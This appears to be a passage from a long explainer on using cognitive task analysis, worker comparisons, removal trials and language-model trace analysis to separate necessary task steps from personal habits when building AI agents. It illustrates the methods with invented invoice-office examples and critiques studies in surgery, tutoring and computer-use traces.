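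Even with prompts, experts omitted an average of 15 steps on the list. They may have forgotten those steps, or they may have had no reason to mention them because the steps were part of someone else's way of operating.

### What a pooled list measures

Suppose an operation requires ten steps, and three surgeons each describe all ten plus five personal steps that the other two don't use. Their pooled list has 10 + 15 = 25 steps. Each surgeon mentioned 15 of them, so the omission rate is 40%, although nobody left out a required step. With six such surgeons, the list grows to 40 steps and the omission rate to 62.5%.

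If a researcher pooled three accounts-payable specialists' descriptions of their work, and only one of them kept a text file, the other two would each be counted as having "omitted" it. The omission rate measures how far one person's account is from the pool rather than from what the task requires. Pooling can also make the rate too low, because a necessary step never gets onto the list if everyone does it automatically and no interviewer asks about it.

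How serious this is depends on how the researchers decided what to include. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) built a gold standard for the same operation at the same university, and the later study may well have used that list. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the purpose of the operation, the equipment, the actions and decisions, and the standards for doing it well. Each surgeon corrected a written version of their own interview. The researchers then merged the six documents and sent the result to all six surgeons to revise again.

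The review by all six surgeons would have let them object to a colleague's quirks. But Campbell and colleagues give no rule for handling a step that only one surgeon had mentioned, and nobody had to show that a patient would be worse off without it. A reviewer may politely leave in a harmless step that a colleague considers important. The review also would not catch an unnecessary convention that all six shared.

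One item on the resulting checklist is a vertical cut of 1.5 to 2.5 cm in the skin, followed by a horizontal cut through the membrane underneath. In its 2015 guidelines, the Difficult Airway Society, a British professional body, recommends the vertical cut only if the clinician cannot feel the membrane through the skin. Otherwise, the clinician makes a single horizontal cut through both skin and membrane. There are arguments for each technique, but a surgeon who followed the British guidelines and made only the horizontal cut would lose a point on the American checklist for omitting a step.

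The colonoscopy study relied only on interviews with the three surgeons and on a single analyst. Sullivan and colleagues divided the steps into "essential" and "supportive" and listed only the essential ones, but they did not say how they told them apart. One listed step, passing the tube into the last part of the small intestine, is marked "optional". Another specifies which way to turn the dials. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledged that there was no established standard and that other experts might have produced different results.

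The surgeons still left out some decisions that would matter to anyone performing the procedure, such as how hard it is safe to push the tube. A developer who wants a fairer estimate could label each item on a pooled list with the number of experts who named it independently and the harm that skipping it would cause. The omission rate for items with a demonstrated harm would then give some indication of how often experts leave out things the task requires.

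### Whether better training results settle the matter

Some evidence for cognitive task analysis comes from how well people learn from it. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon found that training based on cognitive task analysis had an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations over other training, which is usually considered a large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee would score higher than about 81% of the comparison group. The effect varied with the type of cognitive task analysis and the training setting, but these differences don't fairly rank the methods, because researchers used them for different jobs and in different courses.

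Such results show that the interviews collect something useful that ordinary teaching leaves out, but not that every item in the training is necessary. A course that taught 25 necessary steps and five habits would probably produce better results than one that taught only 15 of the necessary steps, and the comparison would not reveal that the habits were unnecessary.

The scoring method can hide this further. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to a course built on their gold standard or to the usual course, then had them operate on a model. Five surgeons scored the operations without knowing which course each person had taken. The group taught from the gold standard averaged 17.75 out of 19 and the other group 15.14, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. But the researchers had derived the scoring checklist from the same gold standard,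 and one group had practiced with an aid based on it. A trainee who copied an expert's habit would have gained a point if the habit was on the checklist. Raters also noted whether the trainee had followed the listed order of steps, so an expert's personal order could count as the correct one. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

The courses also differed in who taught them, since the instructor of the higher-scoring group was one of the surgeons whose interviews were used to build the gold standard. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, note that studies of this kind generally confound the effect of the information from the interviews with the effect of how the designers presented it. They analyzed the teaching in an ongoing experiment and found that more specific information accounted for significantly more of the advantage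 than the choice of format.

That finding supports the interviews as a source of detail, but specific instructions can still be unnecessary. "Copy the total into the text file before approving" is as specific as "ring the number already on file", and a trainee could easily follow either. Only comparing payments made with and without each instruction would show which of them matters.

### An expert in dialogue and an expert alone

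AI developers have begun to collect experts' reasoning directly, often by asking experts to write it down. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) tested whether conversation is a better way to collect chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language) for training language models. Their method pairs an expert with a questioner who knows enough about the subject to follow but not enough to take the expert's shortcuts for granted. The questioner listens for gaps and sometimes changes one of the expert's unstated assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds.

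The subject was judgment about fiction, mainly detective and mystery stories. Xu, the expert, and Zou, the questioner, produced 20 reasoning records from recorded conversations, and Xu wrote another 20 alone on the same topics. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored each record from 1 to 5 on five measures, without being told how it was made. The table shows the average scores.

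| Measure | Dialogue | Written alone | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 | Yes |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | No |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | No |
| Claims tested by changing an assumption | 1.50 | 1.20 | No |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | Yes, in favor of writing alone |

The dialogues scored far higher on naturalness than the solo records, with no overlap between the two. But the scoring rules defined naturalness as visible hesitation, trial and error and self-correction, and Zou and Xu deliberately kept those features when they edited the transcripts. Speech also tends to contain more hesitation, because people tidy up what they write. The result shows that the records differed in style as intended, and the models could probably tell speech from writing without any labels. Zou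 and Xu left the question of whether hesitation makes better training data to a companion study.

The dialogue had no significant advantage on the measures more relevant to separating intent from habit. The two sets of records were practically equal in making assumptions explicit, which is the main purpose of having a questioner. Scores for changed assumptions were close to 1, the score for a record with none. In the invented interview, this kind of question revealed the most about the phone call. Zou and Xu suggest that specially trained questioners would do better, which is possible but untested. The experiment had 20 records of each kind, so it could also have missed a modest improvement.

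The models' scores are a further weakness, because on four of the five measures the reported agreement between the three models was no better than chance. For naturalness and information density, Zou and Xu attribute this to scores too uniform for the statistic to work. For naturalness, that explanation can hold only if they calculated agreement separately within each group. If they calculated it across all 40 records, models that all gave about 5 to the dialogues and about 1 to the others would have had almost perfect agreement. On the completeness measure, Zou and Xu accept that the scoring instructions need work.

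The study also used only one pair, who had designed the method and knew what they hoped to find. Using the same expert for both sets of records rules out differences in expertise, as Zou and Xu say, but Xu may still have written more stiffly alone or talked more freely in company because the theory predicted it. Solo writing may also be a weak baseline, since other researchers have found that a language model's account outperformed experts' own. The practical result is better supported. The pair recorded all 20 dialogues in about three hours, so collecting reasoning this way need not take long.

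None of the five measures concerns whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Zou and Xu do warn that an expert who feels challenged may produce "rationalization noise", a consistent argument that played no part in the original judgment, and they advise choosing people who care more about the truth than about their image. That may help with defensive experts, but the shoppers who praised identical stockings gave the wrong reasons even though they had nothing to defend.

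Experts' stated reasons are hard to check in fiction, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. In an invoice office, the developer can test a specialist's stated reason for waiting by finding or arranging a day when the exchange rates come early.

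## Comparing experts and testing which steps matter

A developer can also learn about one specialist's steps by watching other specialists do the same work. If several people handle the same invoices, some steps will vary with the kind of invoice and others with the person handling it. The developer can see these patterns without relying on the specialists' accounts of their reasons.

### Five specialists and four invoices

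Suppose Ana, the specialist in the earlier examples, and four colleagues, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Emil, each handle copies of the same four invoices. Two invoices are domestic and two are foreign, and one of each kind comes with new bank details. The table shows who takes each step and how much of the variation is associated with the case, the person or neither. The figures are invented.

| Step | Domestic | Foreign | Domestic, new bank details | Foreign, new bank details | Case | Person | Remainder |
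|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones the supplier | Nobody | Nobody | All but Emil | All | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| Copies the total into a text file | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Holds the invoice until 3 pm | Ana | All | Ana | All | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Colors a row yellow | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Compares the invoice with the purchase order | All | All | All | All | No variation | No variation | No variation |

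To calculate the percentages, the analyst scores each step 1 if a specialist took it on an invoice and 0 if not, which gives 20 scores per step. The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and their average. For the phone call, nine of the 20 scores are 1, so the average is 0.45 and the total variation is 4.95. The analyst then replaces each score with the average for its invoice (0, 0, 0.8 or 1) and repeats the calculation, which gives 4.15 for the case. Using each specialist's average instead (0.25 for Emil and 0.5 for the others) gives 0.20 for the person. The remainder is 0.60.

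Whether someone makes the phone call depends almost entirely on the case. Five people with different routines call in response to the same feature of an invoice, which suggests that the task requires this step. Use of the text file depends entirely on the person, which suggests that it is an idiosyncrasy.

The remainder can have different causes. For the phone call, it comes from Emil's one omission, which may have been a lapse. For the wait until 3 pm, it comes from a pattern, because Ana also holds domestic invoices and so differs from her colleagues on some invoices but not others. To tell a lapse from a pattern, the developer would have to give the specialists similar invoices again. If Emil skipped the call on a domestic invoice a second time, someone should ask him why.

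The result also depends on how the analyst describes a step. Suppose that Ana and Ben color the row to tell the colleague, Chloe and Dev leave a note, and Emil sends an email. Coloring the row looks like a quirk that Ana and Ben share, but if the analyst scores "tells the colleague", all five do it every time. It is therefore worth scoring both the action and its function, which the analyst can take from the abstraction hierarchy.

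The developer has to choose the invoices deliberately. Bank details change on only ten invoices in 10,000, so a random sample of 40 has about a 4% chance of including at least one such change, and without one nobody would phone a supplier. Because the invoices are chosen this way, the percentages apply to the chosen invoices and not to an ordinary week.

Variation with the case is also weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because situations trigger habits. If all five specialists had learned from the same supervisor to print foreign invoices for a stamp that the bank no longer requires, whether they printed an invoice would depend entirely on the case.

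Simulation interviews can cover rare cases and large groups. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues describe a study in which 102 anesthesiologists worked through four realistic simulated emergencies and gave interviews about their decisions. Most cognitive task analyses have involved only a handful of people. An accounts-payable office could do something similar much more cheaply, with a test copy of its software and a few made-up invoices.

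### An index that needs no answer key

The developer also has to decide which specialists to compare, and may not know which ones are good at the job. The simplest check is to compare their answers with correct ones, but *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that correct answers are seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need the experts.

David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index that does without them. It rests on two things that any good judge must do, which are to respond differently to different cases and to respond similarly when the same case comes up again:

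CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

The initials stand for Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau. When the answers are numbers, discrimination is the mean square between cases, which measures how much the person's average answers differ from case to case. Inconsistency is the mean square between repeated answers to the same case.

Suppose Ben and Dev each rate the fraud risk of three requests to change bank details, on a scale from 0 to 100, and rate them again a month later. Ben gives 10, 40 and 70 at first and 20, 50 and 80 later. His averages are 15, 45 and 75, so his discrimination is 2 × [(15 − 45)² + (45 − 45)² + (75 − 45)²] / 2 = 1,800. His inconsistency is 50, so his index is 1,800 / 50 = 36. Dev gives 30, 40 and 50 at first and 50, 60 and 70 later. His discrimination and inconsistency are both 200, so his index is 1, which is no better than expected from random answers.

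*Performance-based assessment of expertise* applied the index to data from three earlier studies of experts, including one of auditors. Researchers later tried it on tasks that do have correct answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted toward a target from several distances, and the researchers calculated the index only from how far each ball traveled. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.68 with the golfers' ranking by accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic under time pressure, the correlation was 0.46. In the golf test, a measure of how close each player came to the group's average correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.89. That measure works when the group as a whole is competent, but it can mislead when people agree on a bad answer.

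A high index does not prove that someone is right. A specialist who rated each request by the length of the supplier's name would score high, because the ratings would differ sharply between cases and be perfectly consistent. Habits are also consistent, so the index cannot reveal them. A developer can use it to help choose whose judgments to record, but not to decide which of that person's steps to keep.

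### How many experts to ask

Each additional expert tends to contribute less than the one before. If every expert mentions a random half of the necessary steps, two experts together cover 75% of them, three cover 88% and four cover 94%. A seventh would add less than one percentage point.

In 1994, Chin-Jung Chao and Gavriel Salvendy studied how many steps of a task six expert programmers could report. No programmer could report more than 41% of the steps in diagnosing a fault, 53% of those in debugging a program or 29% of those in interpreting one. Together, the six reported 87%, 88% and 62%. Researchers in medical training often recommend interviewing at least three or four experts, but the 62% figure suggests that even six may be too few for work that depends heavily on interpretation.

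Surgical researchers differ widely in how many experts they consult. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, guidance from a European and an American society of endoscopic surgeons, recommends interviewing typically more than 15 experts, or continuing until the answers contain nothing new. The number depends on how new and complex the operation is and on what the assessment is for. Interviewers go through the operation step by step and ask, among other things, which step is most critical for the patient's outcome. The framework allows three to six months for this work.

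Many projects cannot do that. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* relied on a few experts from a single hospital to examine how errors can arise in an operation that opens the windpipe through the neck. The researchers explained that such analyses take a lot of time and suitable experts can be hard to find. They advised readers to treat their list of steps as a first draft and to be cautious about accepting it as "a correct way" to operate. A developer with recordings from one office should treat the resulting list the same way.

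These numbers concern how much of the work a group of experts can describe. Comparing what experts do raises another sampling problem, because some people in the profession may skip a step that everyone in the sample takes. If one specialist in five skips a step, there is still a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five specialists picked at random will all take it. With 14 specialists, the chance falls to about 4%. Five people trained by the same supervisor are not a random sample, and if they all copied the same routine, they may provide little more evidence than one person would.

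### Steps that everyone takes, and steps that only one person takes

We could not tell from even a perfect sample why everyone compares the invoice with the purchase order. The task may require it, or it may be a convention of the whole profession. When nobody ever omits a step, there are no differences to attribute to the case or the expert, and nobody has seen what happens without the step.

Rules can produce the same uniformity. Until late 2019, the US government's Medicare and Medicaid agency required patients to have a medical history and physical examination within the 30 days before an operation at an outpatient surgery center. *Routine preoperative assessment for cataract surgery is a source of frustration* explains that the agency then left the matter to the centers' policies and the physicians' judgment. Experts have suggested that cataract patients could safely have fewer of these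 examinations, but an agent scheduling cataract operations in 2018 would have had to arrange one every time because the law required it. An agent trained on recordings from 2018 and used in 2020 would have kept a step that had become optional, and its developer could not have foreseen the problem by comparing surgery centers in 2018.

A comparison can also mislead when one expert differs from the rest and is right. Suppose that four of the specialists respond to new bank details by ringing the number in the supplier's email, and only Ben rings the number on file. His check would look like a personal habit, just like Ana's text file, because only he does it. A developer who followed the majority would train an agent to ring the number in the email, which could belong to a forger.

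Methods that work toward agreement carry the same risk. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, found seven articles that reported how researchers drew out the experts' knowledge, and in all seven the researchers interviewed more than one expert. Three used a modified Delphi process, in which experts comment on a shared draft over several rounds until they broadly agree. The others circulated documents for review or held discussions to settle on a final text. These procedures are good at removing one surgeon's quirks, but they can also remove an insight that only one surgeon has.

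Before dropping a step that only one person takes, the developer should therefore ask that person when the step last made a difference. Ben could describe a fraud he caught by using the number on file. The other four could say whether their own method would have caught it.

### Differences that express professional values

Some lasting differences between experts may come from their professional commitments rather than from habit or error. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, argues that experts interpret the same situation differently because they hold different commitments, such as to tradition or innovation, or to efficiency or craftsmanship. In Yuan's model, the constraints of a situation bring an expert's commitments into conflict, and the expert's ways of settling these conflicts develop over time into stable priorities that guide their actions. A recording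 captures only the actions, so someone comparing recordings may mistake a principled choice for a stylistic quirk.

Yuan illustrates this with jade carving. The stones vary in how badly they are cracked, whether their color is uniform or banded, and whether their shape is regular, giving 12 combinations. One carver wants to follow the material and intervene as little as possible, while the other wants control, technical precision and a complete composition. When a stone is badly cracked, banded and irregular, the first carver treats the cracks as natural features and the second treats them as defects to remove. Across the 12 combinations, the two carvers' action sequences differed at 68% of the steps on average.

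Yuan has not tested the argument on real experts. Both carvers are invented, and Yuan gave them opposing priorities, so the 68% comes from that setup and is not evidence about real jade carvers. Yuan describes the model as theoretical and illustrative, and acknowledges that it does not yet include a standard procedure for finding an expert's commitments from interviews or recordings.

A practice that only one expert follows can still serve a purpose. Suppose that Chloe pays small suppliers before large ones because a late payment can ruin a small firm, while her colleagues pay invoices in order of arrival. The comparison would correctly identify this as Chloe's own practice, but unlike the text file, it has a purpose today. The company's managers should decide whether the company shares that purpose. A developer who filtered the practice out as an idiosyncrasy would unknowingly make that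 decision for them.

Chloe's practice should also respond differently from a habit when circumstances change. If the company began paying every supplier the day its invoice arrived, the order of payment would no longer help anyone, so a person who sorted invoices out of concern for small firms would have no reason to continue.

### Removing a step

A developer can test a step directly by removing it, changing the situation that triggers it, or making its outcome worthless. Removing the step shows whether the task needs it. The other two tests show whether a person does the step out of habit, not whether the task needs it.

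Medicine has a good model for a removal test. Many American physicians used to order a standard set of tests before cataract surgery, including an electrocardiogram and a blood count. In *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery*, Schein, Katz and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned the operations of 18,189 patients at nine centers to go ahead with or without these tests. Patients in the group without routine tests could still have a test if a medical problem called for it regardless of the surgery.

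Schein and colleagues found the same overall complication rate in both groups, 31.3 per 1,000 operations. Problems during surgery occurred in 19.2 of every 1,000 operations without the tests and 19.7 with them, and problems afterwards in 12.6 and 12.1. They also compared patients by age and health and found no group that benefited. Professional guidelines now advise against the routine tests.

This design would suit the text file. For several months, the agent could skip the copying on a random half of the invoices, and the developer could compare how many entries went missing in each half. As in the trial, the test should remove only the routine step and leave people free to take it when a particular case gives them a reason. The developer also has to choose the right outcomes to measure. If the agent stopped coloring rows yellow, the payments might show no errors for weeks while the colleague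 kept missing invoices.

With two equal groups of about 9,000 and a complication rate of 31.3 per 1,000, the trial's 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly 5 per 1,000 in either direction. This is precise enough to show that the tests do not prevent a large share of the complications, but not to rule out a benefit to one patient in 1,000.

### Changing the trigger or the outcome

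If a habit depends on its trigger, changing the trigger should disrupt it even though the person's goal is the same. Suppose Ana's text file opens whenever she starts her computer. With her agreement, the developer could stop it from opening automatically at some point during the next month. If she worked all day without noticing, the open window was probably what had prompted her to copy the totals. If she went looking for the file, she may still want the copies, and the developer can ask why.

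The outcome test applies the logic of Adams's rat experiment to people at work. They have to know that the result of the step has become worthless. For the yellow row, the software could automatically notify the colleague of each invoice. For the text file, the company could install a backup that saves every entry and show Ana that it works. If she kept copying totals for weeks, she would be doing so from habit or because she did not trust the backup. Asking her about the backup might show which.

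David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues combined the two tests in a 2011 study of moviegoers. They gave people either fresh or week-old popcorn. In a cinema, people who habitually ate popcorn at the movies ate about as much of the stale popcorn as the fresh, although they disliked it. They ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, or in a cinema when they had to use their non-dominant hand. Changing the usual setting or movement was enough for their dislike to affect how much they ate.

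An office specialist may therefore behave differently in a test room than at their own desk. A simulation with unfamiliar screens could interrupt the habits the developer is looking for. These tests work better in the person's usual software and layout, with one thing changed at a time.

A step that fails the outcome test in one case may still be necessary in others. If the supplier's bank has already confirmed a new account through a secure channel, a specialist who calls the supplier anyway is acting out of habit. But the agent still needs to confirm new bank details when the bank hasn't.

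### The arithmetic of rare safeguards

Removal tests work badly for steps that guard against rare events. Suppose that the agent skips the phone call on 20 changes of bank details and nothing goes wrong. If the true rate of failure without the call is p, the chance of 20 trials without a failure is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

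p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If skipping the call led to a loss 14% of the time, one such test in 20 would still end without a loss. With more trials, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

A failure rate far below 14% would justify the call. If a call costs $4 in staff time and a fraud costs $40,000, calling saves money on average if it prevents a loss in more than one case in 10,000 (4 / 40,000). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that, the company would have to skip about 30,000 calls without a loss. The invented office handles ten changes of bank details a year, so the test would take about 3,000 years.

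The test would also lose money on average. In the earlier example, one of the ten yearly changes was fraudulent. At that rate, skipping 20 calls would save $80 but lead to an average of two frauds, or $80,000 in losses. The developer would have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing no fraud in the 20 changes, and might then conclude that the call was useless.

The same arithmetic gives a very different result for the text file. The company needs about 3L/c trials without a loss, where L is the loss that the step might prevent and c is the cost of taking it. If Ana's time costs $36 an hour, two seconds of copying cost 2 cents. If restoring a lost entry would cost $20, the company needs 3 × 20 / 0.02 = 3,000 invoices without a lost entry, which is less than four months of work. It may be able to check the software's error log instead, without stopping the copying. If an agent's time costs less than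 Ana's, the company would need more invoices, but the test could still be practical.

No feasible trial can justify dropping the phone call, so the analyst has to judge the call by its purpose. To avoid keeping every precaution against an imaginable disaster, the analyst can apply the earlier rule of naming what would get worse without the step, and also ask for evidence that such losses occur, from other companies if necessary.

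The developer can also test part of this reasoning safely by planting forged requests, much as companies send their employees fake phishing emails. Suppose the agent receives 60 forged changes of bank details in a test system where it cannot phone anyone, and the company's other checks catch them all. At 95% confidence, those checks could still miss up to about 4.9% of forgeries. If one in ten requests outside the test is fraudulent, the company could lose money on about one request in 200, so a $4 call could still save it $195 on average.

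## Inferring goals from work records with language models

A language model can read a record of someone's work and describe what the person seems to have been trying to do. The record alone still can't settle which of two equally good explanations is right, but the model also draws on general knowledge of why people do things, which the statistical methods lacked. A model trained on articles about invoice fraud can guess why a specialist phones a supplier whose bank details have changed. It can just as easily guess that the specialist copies totals into a text file to keep a record. The specialist in the invented interview gave that same reason, though it no longer applied.

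### From a screen recording to a tree of goals

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, introduced Task Model Induction, a method that turns a trace into a tree of objectives joined to a procedure. It works in three stages:

1. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, compares the screenshots before and after each click or keystroke and writes down what the person did. A language model then groups these events into actions, such as editing a form, and groups the actions into activities, such as submitting a change request.
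2. The language model sorts the activities into tasks, because people often switch between jobs. It keeps a short profile of each task, including the files, projects and people involved, and adds each activity to the closest task or starts a new one. At the end it merges tasks that have the same goal.
3. For each task, the model builds a tree with the overall goal at the top and the observed activities at the bottom. Separately, it describes the procedure as a sequence of steps, some of which may repeat for every item on a list or until some condition holds. It then combines the two, so that every part of the tree has both a goal and an order of work.

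Jiang and colleagues' instructions to the language model come close to asking for intent without personal habits. They require objectives that don't depend on a particular tool or user. In the combined model, one layer holds requirements that apply "regardless of who executes the task", and another records what this person actually did, including failures. But the language model sees only one person's recording, so it has to guess which steps another person would also need.

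The method also cannot represent a step without a purpose. It has to place every activity under some objective, so it would give the text file one, perhaps "preserve the invoice total". In the tests, it similarly treated recorded operations of the recording software and some browsing unrelated to the task as part of the work. According to Jiang and colleagues, errors mainly of this kind affected about 9% of the objectives.

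A program can include branches, such as phoning the supplier if the bank details have changed and otherwise approving the invoice. Jiang and colleagues left such branches out of the procedure because a trace shows "the strategy the user enacted rather than the unchosen alternatives". A recording of the specialist phoning the supplier does not show that the specialist could have used the secure website instead, or would have held the invoice if nobody had answered. If the specialist used a desk phone, the recording shows only a pause. Even if the call does appear, the procedure has no branch that makes it depend on the changed bank details, so an agent that followed the procedure literally might phone every supplier.

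### What the tests measured

The recordings came from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* by Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), who hired three professionals for each of 16 tasks through the freelance site Upwork and let them choose their own software. Jiang and colleagues used 38 of these sessions, which lasted 42.8 hours in total and covered 15 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design.

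To test how well the method separates tasks, the researchers cut each session into two to four pieces and shuffled together the pieces of 2 to 15 sessions. Across 126 of these mixtures, the method's grouping scored 0.974 for agreement with the true one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, even though nearly all the pairs of tasks shared at least one application. But the researchers created the interruptions artificially, and each session in a mixture came from a separate assignment. A specialist's invoices, supplier queries and month-end reports all concern the same suppliers and would probably be harder to separate.

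Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the method could name the assigned task without being told. One language model judged that the method had done so in 36 of the 38 sessions, and another in 34. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the result reflects the task and not the idiosyncrasies of the person doing it. That is a fair conclusion about the overall goal, but the check doesn't test the rest of the tree. "Approve supplier invoices" would be the right name for the specialist's task whether or not the tree below it included the text file.

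The language model GPT-5.5 judged 74.9% of the method's step descriptions faithful to the recording, compared with 30.3% for an earlier summarizing tool. The gap was smaller when Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, at 87.8% compared with 68.6%. Three further runs of the method averaged 69.1% with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

A faithful description includes a person's habits. Jiang and colleagues found redundant repetition in 84% of the sessions, and the method was supposed to describe it accurately. The 74.9% measures how well the method reports what people did. Such reports are useful for finding habits, but the score does not show that the method can recognize which actions are habits.

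Finally, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the trees helped agents. They took one successful demonstration from each of a benchmark's 20 families of similar tasks. A program converted each resulting tree into a skill, meaning written instructions that an agent can load. An agent running GPT-5 mini completed 18.57% of new tasks correctly with these skills, 14.29% with skills from the best alternative source, and 8.57% with no skills. The gain over the best alternative is 4.3 percentage points, which they report as a 30% relative gain. The percentages would fit a test of 70 tasks, in which case the agent completed 13 tasks with these skills and 10 with the best alternative.

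Skills written by human experts did worse, at 10.00%. Instructions drawn from what someone did can apparently help an agent more than instructions someone wrote. But the benchmark did not count unnecessary steps, so a skill could improve the results while also telling the agent to do something unnecessary, such as maintaining a text file.

The recordings allow a better test because several people did the same task. Jiang and colleagues built a separate tree for each session. A developer could compare the trees and ask about any objective that appears in only one person's work.

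### Describing tutors' thinking from their replies

Other researchers have compared a language model's account of experts' thinking with one drawn from interviews. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) conducted the interviews for *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. They collected 700 text conversations in which a novice tutor replied to a mathematics mistake by a pupil in first to fifth grade. Experienced teachers wrote better replies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used cognitive task analysis with four teachers, two of whom helped develop a framework while the other two checked it. The framework has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy.

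Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, each with the novice's reply and the expert's, and asked it to extract the decisions experts make before replying. One version required exactly three steps, as in the interview framework, and another let the model choose the number. They also had it describe these decisions without seeing any conversations.

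They then tested each account as guidance in two studies. In one, GPT-4o used it to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. In the other, 456 people with no experience tutoring mathematics each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for sounding human.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: how far below the experts' |
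|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Interview framework | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's account, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model's account, conversations and three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's account, conversations and free form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form account from conversations did best in both studies. It scored 0.25 points higher than the interview framework for GPT-4o's replies and 0.52 points higher for the novices. Both differences were statistically significant. Of the novices, 91 received the free-form account and 87 received the framework.

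Most of the advantage was in the caring scores. For GPT-4o's replies, the account raised caring by 0.45 points compared with the framework and usefulness by 0.17, though the latter narrowly missed significance. For the novices, it raised caring by 0.82 points, and the difference in usefulness was not significant.

The comparison put the interviews at a disadvantage, because the framework lists ten strategies, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question, plus "other", but does not say when to use each one. Wang and colleagues had teachers fill in the framework for each conversation. On a scale from −2 to 2, raters' preference for GPT-4's replies over the original tutors' was 0.95 with the teachers' choices, 0.54 with no choices and 0.32 with random ones. Cho and colleagues supplied only the framework, without teachers' choices. Their results show that a language model can write better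 general instructions than that framework, but not that it can explain experts better than a thorough interview would.

### Whether a caring tone is a goal or a manner

A caring tone may be only the teachers' manner, in which case GPT-4o mostly captured how they talk, or it may be a goal, in which case GPT-4o found something important that the framework underemphasized.

The researchers made caring a goal in this work. Wang and colleagues asked the teachers who developed the framework to make the tutors' replies "more useful and caring", and gave their language models a similar instruction along with the framework. Cho and colleagues used the framework without that instruction, which may partly explain the framework's lower score for caring. The omission illustrates how a goal can be left out when everyone involved takes it for granted.

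Particular ways of showing care are a matter of manner. GPT-4o's account included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. About 60% of replies from novices who received it opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of replies written with the account that GPT-4o had produced without conversations. But "Good try" was already a stock phrase on the tutoring platform. In one conversation, a student said that 15 − 6 was 11, and the novice tutor replied only, "That was a good effort." The expert was also friendly, but helped with the subtraction by counting down from 15 to 9 with the student.

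No student read the replies, so nobody has shown that the opening praise helped. Wang and colleagues note that teachers and students may disagree about which replies are caring or useful. A tutoring company could send half its students replies without the praise and see whether those students give up more often or learn less than the rest.

### Checks against copying style

To test whether GPT-4o had merely copied the experts' style, Cho and colleagues varied the number of conversations it saw. With one to three conversations, its account led to unsteady scores, at or below those of the experts' own replies. With more, the scores rose above the experts' and then leveled off. They take this as evidence that the model was learning how experts make decisions. But a model learning a style would also need several examples to find what they share, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

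In a more informative comparison, Cho and colleagues replaced the account with tips from university websites. Tips for tutors who teach writing did worse, even after the researchers swapped in mathematical terms. Two sets of general tips on correcting students did about as well overall, but the account from conversations scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher than them on usefulness. On caring, one set scored 0.31 points higher than the account, and the other did not differ significantly from it.

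This suggests that GPT-4o learned something about teaching mathematics from the conversations. The advantage in caring now seems less likely to reflect hidden expertise, since a web page for tutors produced at least as large an advantage.

The main results held with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the account from conversations did worse than the interview framework. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies. Their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning.

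None of these checks can show whether the account includes habits. If the experts nearly always opened with praise, a model that looks for regularities will list praise as a step, whether or not it helps. GPT-4o also added the reason that acknowledging effort helps maintain "a positive learning environment". The conversations contain the teachers' replies but not their reasons, so GPT-4o had to infer this one, much as the onlookers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did. Another step is to end the interaction by acknowledging the student's progress. Each conversation stops at the expert's first reply, so GPT-4o could not have seen an expert do this.

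### Habits and constraints in KUPAS MASTER

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, describes a commercial platform that builds material for agents from work records, documents and interviews. The report distinguishes nine kinds of content, including attention, judgment, habits and constraints. It uses "habit" for any procedure that recurs across cases, so the category includes both necessary routines and leftover ones. Constraints cover what a person must or must not do.

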